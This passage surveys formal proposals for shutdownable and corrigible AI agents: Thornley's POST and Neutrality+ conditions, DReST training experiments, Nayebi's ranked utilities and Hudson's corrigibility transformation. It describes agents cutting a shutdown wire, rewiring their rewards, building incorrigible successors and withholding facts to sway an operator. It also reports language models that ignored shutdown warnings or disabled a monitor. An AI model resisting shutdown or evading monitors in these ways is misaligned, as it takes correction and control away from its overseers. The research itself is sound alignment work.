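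*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* extends this worry to language models, which first learn from human text. It argues that if AIs made the equivalent of centuries of intellectual progress on their own, the influence of that text would fade, and selection for results would eventually determine how they behaved. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is less pessimistic, especially about AIs of intermediate ability, because their designers don't need to give them long-term goals that would stay safe under extreme optimisation.

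## No preference between early and late shutdown: Thornley's proposal

Byrnes's agent needs a sincere and fairly subtle preference for human control. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes a simpler agent that has no preference about when people shut it down, whatever else it wants.

Thornley calls the condition *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory includes the agent's actions, and its length is the time until shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

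Suppose the warehouse robot's operator will switch it off either at noon or in the evening. The robot can prefer sweeping eight halls by evening to sweeping seven, and sweeping three by noon to sweeping two. But it has no preference between sweeping three halls by noon and sweeping eight, or even eight hundred, by evening.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when offered both, and it lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses X and sometimes Y.

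The robot can lack a preference between three halls by noon and eight by evening in two ways. If it is *indifferent*, it values them exactly equally, so any improvement to one option (a *sweetening*) makes it prefer that option. With nine halls by evening instead of eight, for example, it always chooses the evening. If it has a *preferential gap*, it still chooses at random between three halls by noon and nine by evening.

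POST requires gaps, which make the robot's preferences *incomplete*, so no utility function can represent them. Such a function would have to give three halls by noon the same utility as both eight by evening and nine by evening, yet give nine by evening more utility than eight.

Gaps in an agent's preferences matter because of an earlier theorem of Thornley's, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* examines. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, prevent a press or press the button itself. Under six assumptions, if the agent prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, it reliably prevents the press. If it has the opposite preference, it presses the button. An agent with complete preferences leaves the button alone only if it values the two prospects exactly equally, and even a slight improvement to one of them would make it prefer that one.

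*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses incomplete preferences for another purpose. It treats each option as a shutdown instruction paired with an ordinary act, and requires that preferences about one part not depend on preferences about the other.

### From POST to Neutrality+

A robot in a real warehouse chooses between lotteries over outcomes, because it can't guarantee when it will be shut down. Cutting the wire only makes an evening shutdown more likely. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, call two lotteries *same-length* if they give nonzero probability to the same set of shutdown times, even if the probabilities differ. They argue that a competent agent always faces same-length lotteries, because if it gave a shutdown time zero probability, no later evidence could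 change its mind.

The derivation adds conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to satisfy.

| Starting point | Added conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| POST | Negative Dominance, Acyclicity, Non-Arbitrariness | The agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries |
| That result | If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts | *Neutrality*: the agent never pays to shift probability between shutdown times |
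| Neutrality | Expected-utility conditions at each length, an exchange rate between lengths, Transitivity, a weak independence condition | *Neutrality+* |

Under Negative Dominance, an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second. This rules out preferences between lotteries that have no shutdown time in common.

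Lotteries that share only some shutdown times need a longer argument. Non-Arbitrariness implies that if the agent had any preferences between such lotteries, it would also prefer a lottery that is very likely to give a better trajectory and never gives a worse one. Suppose a two-thirds chance counts as very likely, and consider six lotteries over three equally likely cases. Each number is the number of halls swept.

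| Lottery | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 by noon | 3 by noon | 3 by noon |
| B | 2 by noon | 2 by noon | 5 by evening |
| C | 1 by noon | 4 by evening | 4 by evening |
| D | 3 by evening | 3 by evening | 3 by evening |
| E | 5 by noon | 2 by evening | 2 by evening |
| F | 4 by noon | 4 by noon | 1 by evening |

Each lottery from A to E gives a better trajectory than the next lottery in two of the three cases, and a trajectory of a different length in the third. F compares with A in the same way, so the agent would prefer A to B, B to C, and so on through F to A, which Acyclicity forbids. The same argument works for stricter thresholds if the cycle is longer.

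Under the condition against costly shifts, an agent with no preference among several lotteries won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that violates it to a customer who on Monday happily spins a wheel for an ice cream flavour, though they could have chosen one, but on Tuesday bribes the scooper to bias the wheel. The customer could have changed the odds for free by choosing differently on Monday. If we split each lottery by shutdown time, the agent has no preference among the parts, so the condition implies neutrality.

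Neutrality settles a choice only when one lottery is at least as good at every shutdown time and better at one. Neutrality+ also covers trade-offs. Let u(X | l) be the expected utility of lottery X if shutdown comes at time l. For same-length lotteries with finitely many shutdown times, the agent always chooses X over Y if

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l),

where each sum runs over the shutdown times. The probabilities of those times don't appear.

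The proof trades utility between shutdown times. Suppose X is worth 10 at noon and 2 in the evening, while Y is worth 5 at each. Let Z be a lottery in which shutdown is equally likely at either time, worth 9.5 at noon and 1.5 in the evening. By Neutrality, the agent prefers X to Z. Moving 4 units of Z's utility from noon to evening gives a new lottery worth 5.5 at each time, and the exchange rate makes the agent indifferent between Z and this new lottery. By Neutrality, the agent prefers the new lottery to Y, so by Transitivity it prefers X to Y.

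### The price of a later shutdown

Suppose the robot can sweep as instructed or cut the wire first. Cutting the wire takes as long as sweeping one hall, but it makes a noon shutdown much less likely. The robot's utility is the number of halls it sweeps.

| Action | Chance of noon shutdown | Halls if off at noon | Halls if off in the evening | Expected halls | Sum used by Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
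| Leave the wire | 0.8 | 3 | 8 | 4.0 | 11 |
| Cut the wire | 0.1 | 2 | 7 | 6.5 | 9 |

An expected-utility maximiser cuts the wire, because cutting it yields 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.5 and leaving it yields 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4. It would still cut the wire if doing so lost it three halls instead of one.

A neutral robot leaves the wire alone because it will then have swept one more hall by the time it is shut down, whenever that is. It gives no weight to the better chance of working until evening that it would get by interfering with the wire. It behaves like a maximiser that is certain it can't affect when people shut it down.

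### Which permutations move the choice?

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that the shutdown theorems, including those of Turner and his co-authors, all assume complete preferences. But the general result about retargetable rules doesn't need that assumption, so it can still apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

In a deterministic world where one trajectory ends at noon and three end in the evening, there are 24 ways to assign four different values to the trajectories. A maximiser chooses an evening trajectory under 18 of them. If an agent is instead trained to choose both trajectory lengths equally often, it chooses noon half the time under all 24. Permuting the values can change which evening trajectory it picks, but not how often it picks the evening. The theorem about retargetable rules then holds trivially, because noon and evening are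 equally likely under every assignment in the orbit.

Krakovna and Kramar's reward swap also doesn't affect this agent if shutdown and the recurring state belong to trajectories of different lengths, because a POST agent doesn't compare such trajectories.

Choices between lotteries are less reassuring. If we swap the values of leaving and cutting the wire at each shutdown time, the sums become 9 and 11, and the robot cuts the wire. POST allows this permutation because it changes only preferences between trajectories of the same length. Of the 24 ways to arrange the values 3, 8, 2 and 7, eight make a Neutrality+ robot leave the wire, eight make it cut the wire and eight produce a tie.

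Thornley's argument therefore needs a further condition, *Resisting Shutdown is Costly*. For every way of resisting, the agent must have a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good at every shutdown time and better at one. If cutting the wire must be worse than leaving it at both times, only six of the 24 arrangements remain, and the robot leaves the wire under all six. A maximiser cuts the wire under only one of the six, but that is the realistic one, in which the robot sweeps more halls in a longer day.

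### Gathering resources within a fixed length

Once we fix the shutdown time, the agent's preferences again form an ordinary utility function, and the power-seeking theorems can apply. Suppose the robot can fetch a key that lets it finish in any of three storerooms, or leave the key and finish in a fourth. If the evening shutdown is certain and only the final room matters, fetching the key is better under three quarters of the strict rankings of the four rooms, and POST does not reduce this tendency.

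The frozen screen in the pixel world raises the same issue. If length means the time until people send a shutdown signal, an agent with a frozen screen hasn't been shut down, so frozen and live histories can have the same length. With observation histories, 8/9 of strict rankings still favour staying live. Defining length this way is useful in practice because a neutral robot can still take care not to be hit by a car, but the robot can also have a reason to acquire money or computing power.

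POST also gives no protection in the three-state correction problem. Every episode lasts ten steps, whether or not people correct the agent, so POST allows the agent to prefer not being corrected. To use Thornley's proposal, people would have to shut the agent down before changing its goals.

### Training agents to choose at random

In a Markov decision process, some optimal policy never chooses at random, so an ordinary reward gives an agent no reason to satisfy POST. Thornley and colleagues instead used a series of runs that the agent couldn't tell apart. In each run, it collected coins in a small grid for four steps, or for eight if it entered a cell with a shutdown-delay button. Their reward function, *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories* (DReST), pays less for repeating a length:

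reward for a coin = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the run, N is the number of earlier runs with the length the agent has now chosen, and k is the number of available lengths. c is the value of the coin, and m is the most the agent could collect at that length. They set λ to 0.9. After one long run, a second long run multiplies the reward by about 0.95, while a short one multiplies it by about 1.05.

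The agent can't alternate deliberately, because it doesn't know which run it is in. Thornley and colleagues prove that the optimal policy chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible at whichever length it chooses. They score these two behaviours separately. The *Neutrality* score, which is distinct from the condition above, is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split and 0 for a certain choice. *Usefulness* is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

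In the main grid, ten DReST agents averaged 0.995 for neutrality and 0.900 for usefulness. Ten agents with an ordinary reward averaged 0.199 for neutrality and 0.936 for usefulness, so DReST reduced usefulness only slightly by this measure. The designers don't need to know m exactly. In a separate grid where they didn't divide by m, neutrality stayed above 0.5 when one coin was worth between 0.1 and 10 times as much as the other.

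Those agents each learned a single grid. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids, many rotated or shifted copies of others, and tested them on 200 grids with designs not used in training. DReST agents scored about 0.75 on both measures with each of two standard learning algorithms. Their usefulness scores were 11% higher with one algorithm and 18% higher with the other than those of agents trained with an ordinary reward, perhaps because choosing randomly reduced overfitting.

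*Towards Shutdownable Agents: Generalizing Stochastic Choice*, a later account of this work, tests Neutrality more directly. The experimenters fine-tuned two small language models on choices between certain outcomes, then gave them 500 choices involving chance. Like cutting the wire, one option made later shutdown more likely and raised the expected score, but lowered the score at every shutdown time.

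| Measure | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality score on new tasks | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Average chance of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The models were trained for POST, so the fact that they became less likely to accept a lower score to influence shutdown is some evidence for the predicted link to Neutrality. But a neutral agent would never accept that trade, and the trained models still gave it a substantial probability. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so improved its score at every shutdown time. It may have learned to avoid influencing shutdown in general, which would be safe in this test but isn't what the theory predicts. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama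 model, training reduced the rate of influencing a human overseer from 91% to 47%.

### Would the gaps last?

An agent with preferential gaps can make trades that leave it worse off. Suppose the robot plans to sweep eight halls by evening. It may swap this plan for three halls by noon, since it has no preference between them, and then swap again for seven by evening for the same reason. It now has a plan it likes less than its first. A reflective agent might fill in its missing preferences to prevent such losses.

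Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it. If it has given up eight halls by evening, it can refuse to accept seven. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past options affect a present choice this way, but designers only need an agent that does it. The reply removes one reason for an agent to complete its preferences, but it doesn't show that training will preserve the gaps in them. The experiments measured behaviour after DReST training and didn't test whether further training on ordinary rewards would undo it.

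Neutrality+ also makes the agent's preferences complete over same-length lotteries. Thornley argues that a deployed agent faces only these lotteries. If so, the gaps in its preferences affect its behaviour indirectly, by making it ignore the probabilities of different shutdown times.

### Does the agent obey a shutdown command?

Neutrality removes the robot's incentive to sacrifice anything to delay shutdown, but it doesn't ensure that the robot obeys the shutdown signal. If a trajectory's length is the time until the signal arrives, obeying the signal and ignoring it give trajectories of the same length, and POST allows preferences between those. A robot that could ignore the signal might therefore prefer to keep sweeping. Designers must either make the signal cut the power or train the robot separately to obey it.

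The robot may also resist shutdown if doing so doesn't reduce the number of halls. If cutting the wire left that number unchanged at both shutdown times, the sums would be equal and the robot could either cut the wire or leave it alone. It may also block shutdown by accident, for example by building a factory on top of the only button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley proposes guarding against such accidents with several independent ways to shut the agent down.

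The case is harder if the agent treats successful resistance as evidence of its own power. Suppose a robot expects to sweep 12 halls by evening if it cuts the wire and is still on. The sum for cutting the wire is then 2 + 12 = 14, against 11 for leaving it, so a Neutrality+ robot cuts the wire. Thornley responds that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would devote few resources to resisting and would probably fail. This response addresses the problem of evidence, but not tools that are useful both for the task and for avoiding shutdown.

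The agent might also build other machines that resist shutdown. In the discussion of the later experiments, Thornley concedes that POST doesn't rule this out if building them helps the agent at every possible shutdown time. Exact copies of the agent would also be neutral about when they are shut down. Thornley expects people to notice what the agent is doing, because it wouldn't give anything up to hide this from them in order to delay shutdown.

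### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts that the problem is severe enough to justify this solution. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* challenges one assumption of Thornley's theorem, that the agent doesn't intrinsically care what it does to the button. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. It might then stop because the request persuades it that continuing is dangerous, or because it cares about respecting the request. Thornley thinks it is hard to train an agent to be reliably averse to tampering. Thorstad answers that an agent can heed an urgent warning of catastrophe without being fully aligned.

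Thorstad also rejects Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that goals are drawn uniformly at random, because an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. In experiments, resistance to shutdown also depends heavily on instructions. When Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models, three kept working past a shutdown warning in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to shut down.

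If resistance is rare, the drawbacks of neutrality matter more. Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because they will be better off not paying whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores how not paying affects the chance of jail. In the grids, a DReST agent takes the shorter run half the time, however many more coins the longer one offers, and the usefulness score doesn't count this loss.

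The agent needn't keep choosing randomly between lengths in deployment, where Neutrality+ settles most choices. But it still ignores the effect of its actions on how long it can work. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. Either way, it earns another $100 if people don't shut it down first. The probability that they shut it down first is 0.01 if it works and 0.99 if it steals. Working is worth about $100 on average and stealing about $3, yet a neutral agent steals, because stealing yields a dollar more whenever shutdown happens.

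Thornley accepts that this is a drawback and replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to value honesty as well as money. That works for a theft that people discover and can reverse, but retraining can't undo permanent damage.

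## Rewards for deferring: two designs that score the agent's own actions

Thornley's agent has no reason to give anything up to delay its shutdown. Two other designs go further and reward the agent directly for leaving the decision to people. Nayebi's design rewards it for waiting for approval, and Hudson's rewards it for not refusing a correction that it could have refused.

### Why Nayebi rejects a single reward

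Nayebi begins with an impossibility result, Proposition 1. It concerns environments that the agent can only partly observe and that contain three special elements:

- an action, OFF, after which the reward is 0 forever;
- an action, REWIRE, which permanently replaces the agent's rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any ordinary reward;
- catastrophic states that people want to avoid, but to which the reward function gives a positive reward.

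According to the proposition, no single reward that the agent adds up over time can meet all five of Soares's desiderata across this class of environments. The proof has three parts. OFF is worth 0, so the agent won't choose it if carrying on is worth more. REWIRE is worth more than any honest course of action. For example, if the highest ordinary reward is 1 and γ = 0.9, an honest agent can collect at most 10, while a constant reward of 2.1 is worth 21. If the agent can reach a very rewarding state only by causing a catastrophe, it will cause one.

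The argument depends only on the rewards that follow these choices, so Nayebi extends it to environments where the next observation can depend on the whole past. There, the agent's history of actions and observations replaces its beliefs about the current state. Under these premises, a wider domain doesn't help.

The premises are strong, though. Nobody in the model asks the agent to shut down, and an agent that doesn't switch itself off unasked is doing what the third desideratum requires. If the agent received −1 for every step after ignoring a request, OFF, with its reward of 0, would be the better choice. An agent prefers REWIRE only if it values whatever reward it will receive later. If it judged the action by its present goal, it would have no reason to rewire, since rewiring gets no floors swept. The third part of the proof also needs an environment without REWIRE, because REWIRE would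 otherwise give twice as much reward as the state behind the catastrophe.

### Five ranked utilities

Nayebi's own design is for a version of the *off-switch game*. The agent can propose an action and wait, act without approval, or switch itself off. If it waits, a person either approves the action or switches the agent off. The agent and the person may have different information, and the agent can send a message with its proposal.

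*The Oversight Game* (2025) points out that in the original off-switch game, the agent allows intervention only if it is uncertain about its own utility function and treats the person's choice as evidence about that function. Nayebi's agent doesn't need to be uncertain, because its utility function rewards waiting. The function is a weighted sum of five terms, with example weights below.

| Term | Weight | What it scores | Range |
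|---|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | α₁ = 10 | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | −1 or +1 |
| U₂, switch access | α₂ = 7 | Minus the change in the probability that the off-switch works | −1 to 0 |
| U₃, truthfulness | α₃ = 6 | +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise | −1 or +1 |
| U₄, low impact | α₄ = 5 | Minus the average change in a set of auxiliary values, a version of attainable utility preservation | −1 to 0 |
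| U₅, task | α₅ = 1 | How well the ordinary task goes | −B to B |

Nayebi intends the ranking to be *lexicographic*, so a lower term matters only when the higher ones are tied. Three conditions on the weights are meant to ensure this. They involve B, the limit on task utility, and c_min, the smallest nonzero penalty the impact term can give. With B = 1 and c_min = −0.5, the example weights meet all three.

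| Condition | With the example weights | Lowest total for the right choice | Highest total for the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅ | 10 > 9.5 | Waiting: −2 | Not waiting: −3 |
| α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅ | 6 > 3.5 | Waiting and honest: 10 | Waiting and lying: 5 |
| α₄ > 2Bα₅/\|c_min\| | 5 > 4 | No impact: 15 | Some impact: 14.5 |

In the first row, an agent that waits but lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at its task scores 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2. An agent that acts without approval while everything else goes perfectly scores −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, so waiting is better even in this case. According to Theorem 1, every optimal policy in a single round waits, tells the truth and keeps its impact at zero, and only then pursues the task.

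The second weight, α₂, appears in none of the conditions. In this game, waiting never damages the switch, so the first term already protects it. The third condition is strict if small impacts count. With a c_min of −0.01, α₄ would have to be more than 200 times α₅. In the version published in 2026, Nayebi suggests rounding impacts up to a minimum size or ignoring those below a threshold.

Theorem 1 shows that the agent waits for the person's answer, but the rules of the game ensure that the agent obeys it. If the person chooses "off", the agent has no move that would let it carry on. As with Thornley's proposal, something outside the agent's goal has to make the signal effective.

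Waiting also doesn't guarantee a good result. Suppose the task utility is −2 if the action goes ahead and −1 if it doesn't, and the person approves everything. The agent is then fully corrigible but always produces the worse outcome. Nayebi proves that the expected task utility is at least 0 if being off is worth at least 0 on average and the person switches the agent off whenever that has the higher expected value.

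### A weighted sum is still one number

The five terms are weighted and added to form a single reward for each round, and in the version with many rounds the agent maximises the discounted sum of these rewards. Proposition 1 seems to rule out this approach. Nayebi replies that the proposition doesn't apply because the gaps between the weights give the four safety terms priority over the task.

This reply doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because the proposition covers every scalar reward, however designers construct it. The environment differs, since Theorem 1's game has no REWIRE action. If we add one, an honest agent can score at most 10 + 6 + 1 = 17 in a round, and rewiring yields more than 34, so an agent that counts the replaced rewards will rewire itself whatever its weights are.

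The 2026 version adds to the impact term an auxiliary value that falls from 1 to 0 if the agent's utilities or weights change. With the example weights, the agent then loses at most 5. That loss deters an agent that judges the future by its present utilities from tampering, but not one that expects to receive 34. The solution therefore depends on the kind of agent, or on the absence of REWIRE, not on having five terms instead of one.

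Weights also differ from a true lexicographic ranking when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a plan improves the task utility by 2 but creates a 5% risk that the agent will later act without approval. That risk lowers expected utility by 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the weighted agent accepts the plan, while a lexicographic agent would refuse any such risk. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that only lexicographic utilities give shutdown commands strict priority over all other tasks. But strict priority could leave the task undone, as with Byrnes's paperclip maximiser.

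### What happens over many rounds

Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to a game of T rounds in which the agent learns its utilities imperfectly. The proof compares what the agent gains now by waiting with the most it could lose later, which is

ε₀ = 2γ(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)/(1 − γ).

Each of three safety margins must exceed ε₀. The margins are the gaps between the last two columns of the previous table: 1, 5 and 0.5. The weights add up to 29, so the smallest margin exceeds ε₀ only if γ is below about 0.0085. With γ that low, the agent gives a reward in the next round less than 1% of the weight of a reward now.

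Better weights help only a little. For c_min = −0.5, no choice of weights meets all the conditions when γ is 0.05 or more, although Nayebi gives conditions that suggest γ could be as high as 0.2. The limit is lower because α₁, α₂ and α₃ must all be larger than α₄, so raising α₄ to widen the smallest margin also raises ε₀. Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards when γ is higher, but clipping also limits how much waiting can be worth in a single round.

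The requirement addresses a problem with rewarding an agent for each round in which it defers. Suppose the warehouse robot has the example weights, a γ of 0.9 and ten rounds to play, and that its operator will switch it off in the first round if it waits. Suppose also that the robot scores nothing after shutdown, and leave the task's own reward aside. An obedient robot waits honestly and earns 10 + 6 = 16 in total. A robot that cuts the wire without approval scores at worst −10 − 7 + 6 − 5 = −16 in that round, but the operator can no longer switch it off. It can then earn 16 for waiting honestly in each of the other nine rounds, for a discounted total of about 72. The reward for deferring therefore gives the robot a reason to avoid shutdown. Designers could keep rewarding the robot after an approved shutdown, which would be a form of the compensation that Armstrong proposed.

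Theorem 3 also allows for two kinds of error. ε_model is the largest error in the learned reward, and ε_ctrl is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one. The probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or has an unwanted impact is at most

(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) × C × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1)),

where C adds up the reciprocals of the three margins after subtracting ε₀ from each. If both errors are zero, the probability is zero. In the single-round version of the result, errors of 0.01 each give a bound of 0.05 × 3.2 = 16%. But the last factor grows very quickly when γ is small. With γ = 0.005 and only three rounds, the first factor has to be below about four millionths before the bound says anything at all.

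Two further guarantees are also weak. Nayebi represents the gradual loss of human control by a meter that runs from 0 to 1. If none of the failures above occurs, the theorem guarantees only that the meter has at most a 96% chance of passing 0.9 within ten rounds. The guarantee that people benefit over many rounds requires the worst expected task utility to be at least B, the highest task utility possible.

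### Valuing actions as if the agent had refused

In October 2025, Hudson proposed the *corrigibility transformation*, which turns any ordinary goal into one that accepts corrections. The corrections can be shutdowns or changes of goal, and they must come through a channel the designers have designated. The transformation avoids adding up rewards for deference over time.

The designers first give the agent a free way to refuse. Every action *a* then comes in two versions: a₀, which refuses any correction that arrives during the action, and a₁, which accepts it. Let Q(s, a₀) be the discounted total that the agent would expect under its original goal if it took the action in state s and refused. The transformed goal has a discount rate of 0 and the reward

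R(s, a₀) = Q(s, a₀) and R(s, a₁) = Q(s, a₀) + δ,

where δ is a small bonus. The agent chooses its action as though it were going to refuse, and then accepts because of the bonus.

Suppose the warehouse robot has two minutes. In the first, it can sweep a small hall, which is worth 1, or cut the wire, which is worth 0. If the wire is intact, there is an 80% chance that a shutdown request arrives at the end of that minute. If the robot is still on in the second minute, it sweeps a large hall worth 10. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, its choices in the first minute have these values:

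| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep and accept | 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 | 10.5 |
| Sweep and refuse | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 10 |
| Cut the wire and accept | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9.5 |
| Cut the wire and refuse | 9 | 9 |

A robot with the original goal and no way to refuse would cut the wire, since 9 is more than 2.8. Once it can refuse without penalty, cutting the wire would only waste a minute, so it sweeps and refuses. Under the transformed goal, it sweeps and accepts.

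The robot gets the 0.5 for being willing to accept a request, whether or not one arrives, so the bonus gives it no reason to provoke one. Its discount rate is 0, so it also has no reason to stay on to collect more bonuses. The rewards for correction in the earlier examples went wrong by creating these two incentives.

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the best actions stay the same no matter in which states the designated corrections are made ineffective. The main theorem is that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until a correction arrives, the agent achieves its original goal as well as it would have without the transformation. The theorem requires that the original goal place no value on its own preservation and that the world respond to the agent in the same way whichever goal the agent has.

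Hudson acknowledges a gap in the definition. If cutting the wire took no time, both actions would be worth 10.5 and the robot might do either. If the wire were also in the way of the broom, the robot would cut it. Designers therefore have to ensure that the robot loses reward by disrupting the channel. They must also build a real way to refuse, which would be the easiest way to resist for a robot that didn't learn to accept.

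The transformation in Hudson's revised paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also removes incentives to avoid being overridden partway through an action. Hudson proves that, under a further condition on the environment, any goal with this property must score an action without regard to its actual consequences. That fits Byrnes's suspicion that preferences about future states alone can't make an agent corrigible, although the values Hudson's agent uses are predictions about future states.

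### Shutdown tiles, fruit and coding problems

Hudson tested the transformation in the grid with two shutdown tiles, only one of which was designated. Each active tile sends a shutdown signal 90% of the time. The agents first learned from examples of efficient routes and then practised on their own. The table gives the results of 64 training runs per method, with both tiles active.

| Method | Accepted designated shutdown | Refused it | Disabled the designated tile | Reached the goal |
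|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 6.3% | 78.1% | 10.9% | 87.5% |
| Small reward for shutting down | 6.3% | 78.1% | 10.9% | 85.9% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9.4% | 75.0% | 10.9% | 85.9% |
| No ability to refuse | 0.0% | 0.0% | 62.5% | 48.4% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89.1% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 10.9% |

The transformed agents accepted nearly every signal they received. When the designated tile was inactive, they reached the goal in every run, so their low score in the last column comes from obeying shutdown signals. The agents that couldn't refuse a signal usually went to disable the tile instead, just as the robot with the original goal would cut its wire.

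In the fruit-picking experiment, a correction changed the agent's goal instead of shutting it down. Where fruit was scarce, the transformed agents accepted a correction in 95% of episodes, compared with 74% for agents that got a large reward for being corrected and 5% for agents with standard training. Where fruit was plentiful, the first two groups accepted corrections at almost the same rate.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, without training them. Each worked on 64 coding problems under a monitor that it could switch off. The models switched it off in 88%, 33% and 100% of the problems. When Hudson instructed them to act as though they would switch it off, but not to do so, the rates fell to 3%, 0% and 0%. This shows that the models could follow an instruction to behave like a transformed agent, but not that they would acquire such a goal in training. The instruction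 also forbade the act that Hudson was measuring.

### Which permutations are left?

Both designs fix one part of the reward and let only the rest vary with the task. This removes some of the permutations that the theorem about retargetable rules requires.

The warehouse robot that obeyed a press but made its other choices by expected utility cut the wire under four of the six orderings of the two halls and being off. With Nayebi's weights, in a single round, it cuts the wire under none of them, because cutting it without approval scores at most −3 and waiting scores at least −2, however we set the task values. The task still determines which hall the robot proposes to sweep, so the robot is retargetable from one hall to the other, but not from waiting to acting without approval.

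This is the stubborn rule from the Pac-Man example, used for a better purpose. It covers more than a ban on particular acts, because U₁ penalises every act that nobody has approved.

We can assign the values 1, 0 and 10 to sweeping the small hall, cutting the wire and sweeping the large hall in six ways. With the original goal and no ability to refuse, Hudson's robot cuts the wire in four of the six cases. With the transformed goal, it accepts corrections in all six but still cuts the wire in the three where cutting is worth more in itself than sweeping the small hall. The transformation removes the bias towards cutting without making the robot avoid it. By Hudson's definition, the robot is corrigible in all six cases because it never cuts the wire *in order to* avoid a correction, but the operator's request still fails to arrive whenever the wire is cut.

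The counts change if we also permute the fixed parts. The values of U₁ are +1 for waiting and −1 for each of the other two moves, and only one of the three ways to assign them to the moves favours waiting. Moving Hudson's bonus from accepting to refusing makes every transformed agent refuse. Neither design is an exception to the theorem, because each keeps its term for deference fixed, which leaves the permuted rewards outside the set Θ.

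### Successors

Both designs need further assumptions to cover any new agents that the original agent builds. In Nayebi's game, the action that creates a new agent copies the five utilities into it by definition. Soares's fourth desideratum is therefore built into the rules rather than derived from the agent's incentives.

Nayebi also considers attackers who overwrite an agent's values. No program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such a program could also solve the halting problem. That problem, predicting whether any given program will stop, is provably unsolvable. People can still run an agent many times for a limited number of steps and count violations. But an agent counts as safe under Nayebi's test if its estimated violation rate is below 25%, so one that misbehaves in 10% of runs would usually pass.

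Hudson adds a penalty for creating incorrigible agents and lets each agent refuse corrections on behalf of all its descendants. A correction to a descendant then takes effect only if the descendant and all its predecessors accept it. The transformed goal rewards them for accepting. The penalty requires a complete list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. If an incorrigible agent would be very useful, an agent has a strong reason to find a way of creating one that isn't on the list. Hudson describes this model as stylised and notes that it leaves open what counts as creating an agent.

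### What the agent tells people

An agent that waits for approval can still influence the operator's decision. When the first four of Nayebi's terms leave a choice between truthful messages, the agent sends the one with the highest expected task utility. Suppose the robot gets 1 for sweeping and 0 otherwise. It can truthfully report that the floor is dusty, or that the floor is dusty and the varnish is still wet. If the operator approves 90% of the time after the first report and 10% after the second, the robot sends the first and doesn't mention the varnish.

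Nayebi answers that the impact term blocks true statements that mislead people into doing something irreversible. This works only if at least one of the auxiliary values changes with the damage. If none of them depends on the varnish, both messages have the same impact score.

Hudson's transformation doesn't address honesty either. Of the three requirements in *Human Control*, it covers only obeying a request to shut down. The other two, keeping people well enough informed to make the request and being able to shut down without causing harm, have to come from the original goal. The robot gains nothing from talking the operator out of a request that it could refuse without losing anything, but it may still hide bad news if that helps it sweep.

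The transformation also does not remove the agent's incentive to resist corrections from outside the designated channel. This is partly deliberate, because a robot that let any passer-by reprogram it would be dangerous. In an informal account of the work, *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson suggests that people could still use the designated channel to interrupt an agent that tried to seize power to block corrections from elsewhere.

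### Would a trained agent adopt the goal?

Theorem 3 allows for errors in the learned reward but assumes that the agent comes close to maximising that reward. The July 2025 version of Nayebi's paper proposed ways to estimate each term for a language model, such as measuring deference by the probability that the model stops. The 2026 version is more cautious and says that the results aren't a ready-made solution for current models. Neither version reports a training experiment.

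Hudson's agents learned the intended behaviour in small grids. The transformation has an advantage in training because the rewards for accepting and refusing use the same estimate of Q, so the bonus favours accepting however inaccurate that estimate is. But a poor estimate could still lead the agent to choose the wrong action to begin with, including cutting the wire.

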